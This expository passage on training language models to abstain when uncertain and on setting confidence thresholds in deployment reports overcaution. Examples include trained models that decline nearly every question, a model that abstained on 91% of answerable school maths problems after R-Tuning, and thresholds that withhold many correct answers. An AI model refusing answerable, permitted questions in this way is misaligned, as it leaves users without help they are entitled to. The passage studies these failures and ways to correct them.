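That suggests that the model really did get better at choosing which questions to decline. How much better is uncertain, because training may have changed the candidate answers, and unequal widths can make a stricter criterion look like better sensitivity. The model may also have learned to act on evidence it already had, which would improve its decisions without giving it new information about which answers are right.

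Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, this time with documents available. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, by the formula from the section on thresholds.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They say the positive reward encourages too much abstention, and they prefer a reward of 0. But they compare the models by net score, which favors the model trained on it. For an operator with an error penalty of L = 3, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 is the best of the three.

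Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each of several error penalties. On difficult maths problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with no penalty got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. Training with a penalty of 1 lowered the share of right answers by about one point and the share of wrong answers by five. A penalty of 10 lowered right answers by about 26 points and wrong answers by nearly nine, which is still worthwhile for someone whose real penalty is 10. On logic puzzles, each model generally scored best when the test penalty was close to its training penalty, as expected if the reward sets the threshold for answering.

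A fixed reward treats every question alike, although the model's training attempts help indicate which questions are hard for it. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the credit for abstaining on each question according to how consistent those attempts are. This method beat the fixed three-valued reward on 17 of 31 datasets, barely more than half, without losing accuracy. The benefit is therefore modest for the added complexity.

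### Adding questions with no answer

Shi and colleagues instead replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of unanswerable maths problems, up from 8%, and 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a set of only 40 competition problems. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on ordinary maths fell from 36% to 25%.

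This reward teaches a model to detect faulty questions, but not to withhold doubtful answers. When a question has an answer, "I don't know" still earns 0, the same as a mistake, so the model should guess however unsure it is.

Shi and colleagues tested no factual questions that have answers, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. This makes it hard to read the 99% figure as they do, as a sign that the models reason about the limits of their knowledge. They also don't report how often the models declined answerable maths problems, so we can't separate the models' ability to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones (sensitivity) from their general readiness to decline (the criterion).

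A model could also learn to recognize superficial signs of editing in a problem. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and two of the researchers checked a sample and found about 13% of it faulty. Some of the training may therefore have rewarded the model for refusing problems it could have solved.

### When a penalty teaches a model to refuse everything

In the logic-puzzle experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues, the model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every question. With a penalty of 10, the model at one point abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but that rate later fell to about 10%.

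Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, propose that if answering everything would score below zero on average, early training pushes the model towards abstaining even on questions it can answer. As it answers less, it has fewer attempts to learn from. In their simplified model, the learning signal is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of answering. This product falls from 0.25 when P is 50% to about 0.01 when P is 1%.

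Developers often add a term that pulls a model back towards its original behavior, but the same factor weakens that term too. The average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. In a test, within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model later escaped this outcome in a single run, as the theory predicted. The proofs assume a simpler mechanism than a real language model has, so these small experiments matter more than the exact formulas.

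Che and colleagues identify another problem in *GRPO*, a popular training algorithm that TruthRL also uses. GRPO adjusts the reward for each attempt at a question by subtracting the average reward of all the attempts and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight attempts are abstentions and one is a wrong answer. The wrong answer's adjusted reward is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 100, because the standard deviation grows along with the penalty. A lone right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. When answers are rare, the algorithm therefore trains the model as if the penalty were 1. A developer who set a penalty of 4.5 to get a threshold of 82% would get 50% instead.

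An unreliable grader can have the same effect as an excessive penalty. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded TruthRL's answers with a rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got the rest wrong. The rule presumably rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, so answering earned less reward on average than abstaining.

### Rewards for honest confidence

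Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the operator applies a threshold afterwards. Damani and colleagues had already trained models this way. Their reward is one point for a right answer minus the Brier score, as described in the section on scoring rules. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs to read. Two thirds of the questions were missing one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The trained model got 62.1% right and had an expected calibration error of 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correctness.

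Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same reward to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and maths problems. They also modified a log-type reward so that it no longer favours deliberately wrong answers. The modified reward keeps confidence within fixed limits, such as 1% and 99%, and is rescaled so that a deliberately wrong answer at the lowest confidence earns 0. With those limits, the answer in the earlier example earns 0.26 when the model honestly reports 40% confidence.

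The Brier reward weights every threshold equally, while the log reward gives more weight to those near 0% and 100%. The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence in the two studies.

| Training | HotpotQA (Damani) | Six other datasets (Damani) | BeyondAIME maths (Wu) | SimpleQA (Wu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | – |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
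| Log-type reward | – | – | 0.85 | – |

The Brier reward improved discrimination everywhere, so it did more than lower the model's confidence uniformly. The right-or-wrong reward made confidence reports slightly worse in one study and better in the other. BeyondAIME has only 100 problems, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.85 is uncertain, but the Brier version also had the higher AUROC on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics exams. The log version produced the larger rise in right answers per wrong answer, averaged over all thresholds.

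A model can report its confidence better without having better evidence. On HotpotQA, the probabilities that the right-or-wrong model gave to the words of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for the stated confidence of the model trained with the Brier reward. Those probabilities already contained information about whether an answer was right, and the Brier reward mostly taught the model to report it in calibrated form.

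On the six other datasets, however, the answer probabilities reached only 0.60, while the trained reports reached 0.68. On maths, the Brier-trained model's own reports reached 0.67, but a separate model that Damani and colleagues trained to judge the right-or-wrong model's solutions reached 0.78. The Brier-trained model's reports therefore did not use all the available evidence.

Training can supply a confidence score with little extra effort. Some algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward. Wu and colleagues used the critic's final prediction as a confidence score and got an AUROC of 0.88 on BeyondAIME, with a much lower calibration error than the model's stated confidence. Developers who discard the critic after training may lose a useful confidence score.

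### One model for any threshold

A three-valued reward fixes one threshold for everybody. Attempts to train one model to follow whatever threshold the user asks for, by stating a random threshold in each training prompt and setting the penalty to match, have had little success. Wu and colleagues tried this first, but their model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and too often when the threshold was zero. Mohamadi and colleagues did slightly better. Their single model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but only by 8 percentage points over the full range, compared with 34 points for separately trained models.

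He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure by Wu's group to GRPO's division of rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose half the attempts at a question are wrong and half are abstentions. A wrong answer earns −1 at a threshold of 50% and −9 at 90%, but after GRPO's adjustment, a wrong answer counts as −1 and an abstention as +1 at both thresholds. The threshold makes a difference only if the attempts include a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and such mixtures were rare.

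Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. The penalties then keep their full size, which creates a new problem. At a threshold of 99%, a wrong answer earns −99 and can swamp everything the model learns from lower thresholds. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)^b:

- a right answer earns (1 − t)^b
- an abstention earns 0
- a wrong answer earns −t(1 − t)^(b − 1)

This scaling changes how much each threshold contributes to training, but not when answering is better than abstaining. The exponent b rises steadily from 0, which gives a strong signal early on, to 1, which keeps the later stages stable. The model never learned to distinguish the thresholds when b was fixed at 1. It did learn to when b was fixed at 0, but its abstention rate swung sharply during training. Putting the division back made the model insensitive to the threshold again.

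He and colleagues trained Qwen models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 maths and HotpotQA questions. Across eight benchmarks, raising the stated threshold from 10% to 90% increased the smaller model's abstentions from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%. On AIME problems, the model responded even to small changes in the threshold, and its accuracy generally met the target. When it had to answer, the smaller model's accuracy was 57.4%, only slightly below the 58.2% for right-or-wrong training.

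RLEC mainly improves control over the criterion. For the 30-billion-parameter models, its risk-coverage curve was about the same as that of a model trained with the Brier reward, slightly better with all questions pooled and slightly worse with the benchmarks weighted equally. An operator who can compare a confidence report with a threshold in software would get much the same tradeoff from the Brier reward. RLEC's advantage is that it could abstain more at strict settings. The Brier-trained model reported confidence only in steps of ten percentage points, which didn't allow a finer choice of threshold.

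### Transfer to new subjects

Training a model to abstain on one subject can make it abstain too often on another. Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL with an older method, R-Tuning, which finds questions a model gets wrong in all of 256 attempts and trains it to answer them with "I don't know". After R-Tuning on CRAG's factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K's school maths problems, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model trained with TruthRL's reward abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right. Learning from its own graded attempts seems to have made the model less likely to abstain because a question looked unfamiliar.

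Confidence reports can transfer too, though their calibration often suffers. After training on maths alone, the model that Wu and colleagues trained with the Brier reward had an AUROC of 0.70 on SimpleQA, up from 0.56. But it got only 5.8% of the questions right, and its confidence was still far too high. If it had answered whenever its confidence was at least 50%, it would have fabricated answers to at least 40% of all the questions. Its reports would need relabelling on factual questions before anyone could apply a threshold to them.

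Preparing a model for this kind of training can also make it less accurate. Damani and colleagues trained one maths model on 500 written examples of how to analyse its own uncertainty before they started rewarding it. This raised the AUROC on other subjects from 0.60 to 0.66, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect that training on the examples caused the model to lose some of what it had learned earlier.

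Factual recall is the hardest case for RLEC. On a checked version of SimpleQA, the 30-billion-parameter model got 8.3% right when it had to answer everything. When it could abstain, about 9% of the answers it gave were right, judging by its average shortfall from its accuracy targets. It declined many questions, but it was almost as likely to decline those it would have got right as those it would have got wrong.

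## Using a threshold in a deployed system

An operator doesn't have to rely on the model to apply a threshold. Software around the model can take a confidence score for each answer, compare it with a cut-off, and withhold the answer if the score is too low. Setting this up takes five steps:

1. Choose a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones on the operator's own questions.
2. Collect a few hundred questions from real use, run the whole system on them, and mark the answers.
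3. Use those questions to set the cut-off, and check what share of questions the system would still answer.
4. Decide what the user gets in place of a withheld answer.
5. Keep checking the system after launch.

Coverage often has a practical minimum. If withheld questions go to staff who can handle 300 of the 2,000 that arrive each day, the system has to answer at least 85%. The operator can set the cut-off at the score that 85% of the collected questions exceed, which doesn't require marking any answers, and use the marked answers to check whether accuracy at that cut-off is acceptable. If it isn't, the cut-off has to be higher, and some users will have to be told "I don't know" without being passed to staff.

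### Conformal abstention

More often, the operator starts from an error limit. The obvious method is to pick the lowest cut-off that meets the limit on the marked questions, but with few questions that cut-off may pass by luck. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, add a small correction that comes with a guarantee. For n marked questions and an error limit α, their rule picks the lowest cut-off at which

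(wrong answers given + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

Suppose an operator has 200 marked questions and wants wrong answers on at most 10% of questions. The score is the number of extra samples, out of ten, that agree with the model's answer. (The counts are invented.)

| Cut-off | Answers given | Wrong answers | (Wrong + 1)/201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 70 | 35.3% |
| 5 | 150 | 36 | 18.4% |
| 7 | 118 | 20 | 10.4% |
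| 8 | 100 | 15 | 8.0% |
| 9 | 84 | 11 | 6.0% |
| 10 | 62 | 6 | 3.5% |

The rule picks 8. Without the correction, a cut-off of 7 would have passed, with exactly 20 wrong answers in 200.

The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the marked questions and the next one can be treated as if they came from the same shuffled pile. The added 1 allows for a wrong answer to the next question. At most 20 of the 201 questions then get wrong answers, and the next question is no more likely than any other to be one of them, so its chance of getting a wrong answer is at most about 10%. This holds even if the score is uncalibrated or poor, though a poor score means that the system has to abstain more.

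The guarantee keeps the error rate to 10% only on average over all the sets of marked questions that the operator might have collected. If the score were fine enough to use the full allowance of 19 wrong answers, nearly half of those sets would give a true error rate above 10%, and about one in 20 would give a rate above 13.6%. An operator who wants to be 95% sure of staying under 10% can allow only 12 wrong answers, which moves the cut-off to 9 and reduces coverage from 50% to 42%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues test several stricter rules of this kind.

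The 10% limit also applies to an average over questions. A system that gives wrong answers to 3% of everyday questions and 35% of medical ones meets the limit if a fifth of the questions are medical.

The limit also applies to all questions, including those the system declines. At a cut-off of 8, the system gives 15 wrong answers in 100, so 15% of the answers users see are wrong. A system that never answers meets any limit, as *Pause and Reflect* (2026) points out about a similar rule. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that the error rate among the answers given is more useful, because users can see whether the system has answered. They start from the identity

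accuracy among answers = share of right answers kept × overall accuracy / coverage

In the example, the cut-off of 8 keeps 85 of the 130 right answers (65.4%), so this is 65.4% × 65% / 50%, or 85%. Xu and colleagues replace the first and last terms with cautious bounds, but they treat the middle term, overall accuracy on the marked questions, as exact. Their guarantee is therefore only approximate when there are few marked questions.

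*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes other methods that limit errors among the answers given, a limit that is much harder to meet. In the table, only a cut-off of 10 keeps errors below 10% of answers (6 out of 62), and with so few answers the true rate could be as high as 18%.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested their rule with Gemini Pro, a 2023 model, on puzzles about when someone could have visited a place. With a 10% limit on wrong answers and 3,200 marked questions, the model answered about 8% of new questions wrongly. It abstained on 12% when the score was agreement between samples and on 22% when it was log-probability. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores did about equally well. Small sets of marked questions led to needless abstention. With only 15, the rule allows no wrong answers among them, and the model abstained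 on about half of the questions.

The guarantee covers only what the grader counts as an error. The researchers checked 100 of the puzzle answers by hand and found that their automatic grader had misjudged four, so they allow for a true error rate up to five percentage points higher than the measured one.

### When the questions change

If new questions differ from the marked ones, the guarantee no longer holds, and the calculation will not show that it has failed. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, measured this with a related method. It returns a set of multiple-choice options that should contain the right one 90% of the time. They tested 16 open models, setting the cut-off on one subject and testing it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several did so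 on more than half.

Their remedy gives more weight to marked questions that resemble the new ones. It needs a batch of new questions but no answers to them. It brought the results closer to 90% but made the sets somewhat larger. The equivalent for abstention would be a stricter cut-off when the marked questions are a poor match for the new ones.

A cut-off can become unreliable when the context around a question changes, even if the question stays the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), the share of prediction sets containing the right answer fell from 90% to 74% when the model saw other AI agents unanimously give a wrong answer. An operator who adds a second agent, a search tool or a new system prompt should therefore set the cut-off again.

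### What replaces the answer

The best replacement depends on why the score is low. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, note that a model may be uncertain because the question is ambiguous or because the model doesn't know the fact, and that one number can't show which. If the samples disagree because they are based on different interpretations of the question, the system should ask the user what they meant. If they are based on the same interpretation but give different facts, a search is more useful.

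The system can also give a less specific answer. In the earlier Forth Bridge example, no single year would pass a 75% threshold, but all ten samples support "in the late nineteenth century". *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes a conformal method that moves to less specific claims until one is reliable enough.

Questions that need a professional's judgment, or where an error would have serious consequences, should go to a person. The system should pass on the withheld answer only if staff will check it properly, since they may otherwise just approve it.

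Answers produced after a search need their own threshold, because they come from a different process and the questions that reach the search step are the ones that were hard for the model.

### Long answers

A single score for a long answer is rarely useful. If a biography makes 30 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the biography has only a 55% chance of being error-free. For that chance to reach 90%, each claim would need to be 99.6% likely to be right.

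The usual solution is to split the answer into separate claims, score each one and delete those below a cut-off. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested a conformal version, which sets the cut-off using answers whose claims have already been marked true or false. For each marked answer, they find the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim. With 99 marked answers and a target of 90%, they use the 90th lowest of these cut-offs. A new answer then has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims, provided it resembles the marked ones.

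At strict targets, however, the filter often deleted everything, and an empty answer counts as error-free. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how many answers are not empty and whether the remaining text answers the question. Omissions can be dangerous too, so *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, controls fabrications and omissions separately.

The share of error-free answers also fell far below the target when Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the marked answers brought the share back up, but the filter then left many more answers empty. A better cut-off can't fix this, because the scores couldn't separate the false claims from the true ones.

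Deleting claims one at a time can also damage the text. If the filter removes "She won the prize in 1987" but keeps "She won it again in 1994", the remaining sentence refers to an earlier win that the reader hasn't been told about. Marking a doubtful date is often better than deleting it.

### Conversations and retrieved documents

In a conversation, later answers build on earlier ones. Suppose a model is 90% sure which law applies to a case, and 90% sure of the filing deadline if that law applies. Each answer passes an 85% threshold, but the chance that both are right is only 81%. The system should account for its doubt about the first answer when estimating its confidence in the second, or recheck the first answer in a new conversation before building on it.

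*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured fabrication in three-question conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A language model wrote the follow-up questions. The tested models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge looked up the sources. A claim failed if its source didn't exist or didn't support it, so a true claim with a bad citation also failed. For programming, the judge instead looked for invented packages and functions, and a single one failed the whole response.

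| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| With web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| With web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Newer models probably do better, but failure rates also changed over the course of a conversation. They rose in the three subjects with citations, where between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first answer came back later. In programming, the rate fell, apparently because the requests narrowed from building a program to fixing one function. Fan and colleagues also found that models abstained much more on short factual questions than in long open-ended answers. A cut-off tested only on short questions may therefore be a poor guide to how a system behaves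 in a long conversation.

Web search helped a lot, but mainly with invented sources. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28% to 6%, while the share that the source didn't support fell only from 74% to 52%. One model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but claimed that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Unsupported claims remained common partly because many papers were available only as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results.

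An answer based on documents therefore needs two checks. The first is whether the document supports the claim, which a separate model can judge by comparing the two texts. The second is whether the document is accurate, current and about the same thing as the question. If the system retrieved last year's tax rules for a question about this year's, the answer can score high on the first check and still be wrong.

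### What users do with confidence

An operator can also show users the model's confidence with each answer and let them decide whether to rely on it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge a model's answers from its wording. The 301 participants, all in the United States, each saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o. They estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's own probabilities.

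The first 122 participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. Their estimates of whether the answers were correct had an AUROC of about 0.59–0.60, barely better than guessing, while the models' own probabilities reached 0.75–0.78. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. The ordinary explanations conveyed very little of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

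The other 179 participants saw explanations that varied in length and began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They understood these phrases and adjusted their estimates. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's probability, calibration and discrimination both improved.

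Matching the phrase to the model's probability improved participants' estimates, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When participants changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A warning is useful mainly to someone who has another way to find the answer, so a hedged answer should come with a link, a search button or a person to ask.

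Letting the software choose the phrase from a tested score is safer than letting the model choose its own wording. An operator can test the effect on users with a study like *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026). Its participants saw eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and could check them online. Uncertainty was marked on single words, on reasoning steps, on the whole response or not at all. Good markings should lead people to check wrong answers more often than right ones.

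### The commercial objections

ScienceAlert published an argument that the threshold remedy would ruin the product, asking readers to imagine ChatGPT answering "I don't know" to 30% of queries. Users who want an answer might switch to a chatbot that always gives one.

Yona and colleagues agree that abstention loses many correct answers. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting errors to 5% meant withholding 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, near the top of the range they found in published results, the model still had to withhold about 28%.

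Those figures may understate how many right answers the threshold discards. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, they correspond to limiting errors to 5% of all questions. Limiting errors to 5% of the answers given would discard about 94% of the right answers at an AUROC of 0.71, and about 46% at 0.85.

Yona and colleagues propose hedging instead of abstaining, so users still get doubtful answers, with a warning. A false statement with an honest warning isn't a fabrication, since the model doesn't present it as fact. Whether hedging is better than abstaining depends on whether users heed the warning. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, an error loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then loses 0.6 points on average if the model presents it as fact. If a warning reduces the loss from an error to 1 point and the value of a right answer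 to 0.8, the hedged answer gains 0.08 points on average, slightly better than abstaining. If users ignore the warning, the average loss is 0.6 points again. Hedging also doesn't prevent errors the model makes with high confidence.

Yona and colleagues answer the objection that users prefer confident answers by arguing that a warning can be small, such as a flag on one date or one line of code. This is plausible, but they offer no usage data. A provider could test it by giving random groups of users different cut-offs and comparing how many return after a month. The result would probably vary by product, since users of a legal research tool have more to lose from an invented case than people asking a chatbot for film trivia. The 30% figure also depends on the questions people ask. GPT-5-mini abstained on more than half of SimpleQA, but those questions are unusually hard, and many everyday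 requests are easier or have no single right answer.

The other commercial objection is that good confidence estimates require too much computing. Taking ten extra samples for every answer would require about eleven times as much computing for generation. But an operator can start with a score that needs little computing, such as token probability, and take extra samples only when that score falls near the cut-off. If that happens for 20% of questions, the system generates an average of three answers per question instead of eleven. Comparing the samples needn't take much computing either. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues did it by asking a model, in a single prompt, how many of the ten match.

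Checking claims against documents can take even less computation. Chen and colleagues found that a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another did as well as much larger language models. They estimate that it uses less than a hundredth of the computation, but their figures for a single run of the small model and of gpt-oss-20b imply about a thirtieth, which is still a small amount to add.

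### Signs of a failing threshold

Coverage is the easiest measure to monitor because it doesn't require marking answers. If a system normally answers half of 1,000 daily questions, chance alone will move that share by up to about three percentage points on most days. A larger fall suggests the questions have become harder or less familiar. A sudden rise may be worse, because a new model version may simply report higher confidence or answer more readily, as DeepSeek's agents did between V3.2 and V4 Pro.

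Errors at high confidence are harder to see, and users can report only the errors they notice. The operator should check a random sample of high-confidence answers every week. If 97% of these answers are normally right, a sample of 100 will contain about three errors, and eight or more would occur by chance only about once in 100 weeks.

The operator should also check whether some of the withheld answers are right, so the system has to store them. This is the only way to find out whether it is withholding too many right answers, and it helps to explain uneven refusals. Suppose a system declines 20% of questions in English and 50% in Welsh. The extra refusals are justified if the model is less accurate in Welsh. But the confidence score may also be lower for reasons unrelated to accuracy, for example because the model's Welsh answers vary more in wording. Answers just below the cut-off should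 be about equally likely to be right in both languages. If 85% of those in Welsh are right and only 60% of those in English, the system is withholding too many right answers from Welsh speakers, and each language needs its own cut-off. The same comparison works for subjects.

Repeated questions are another warning sign. Users who get "I don't know" often rephrase and try again, and each attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to pass the threshold. If a wrong answer has a 10% chance of passing each time, the chance that at least one passes in three independent attempts is about 27%. The system can reduce this risk by recognising repeated questions and continuing to abstain unless the user adds new information.
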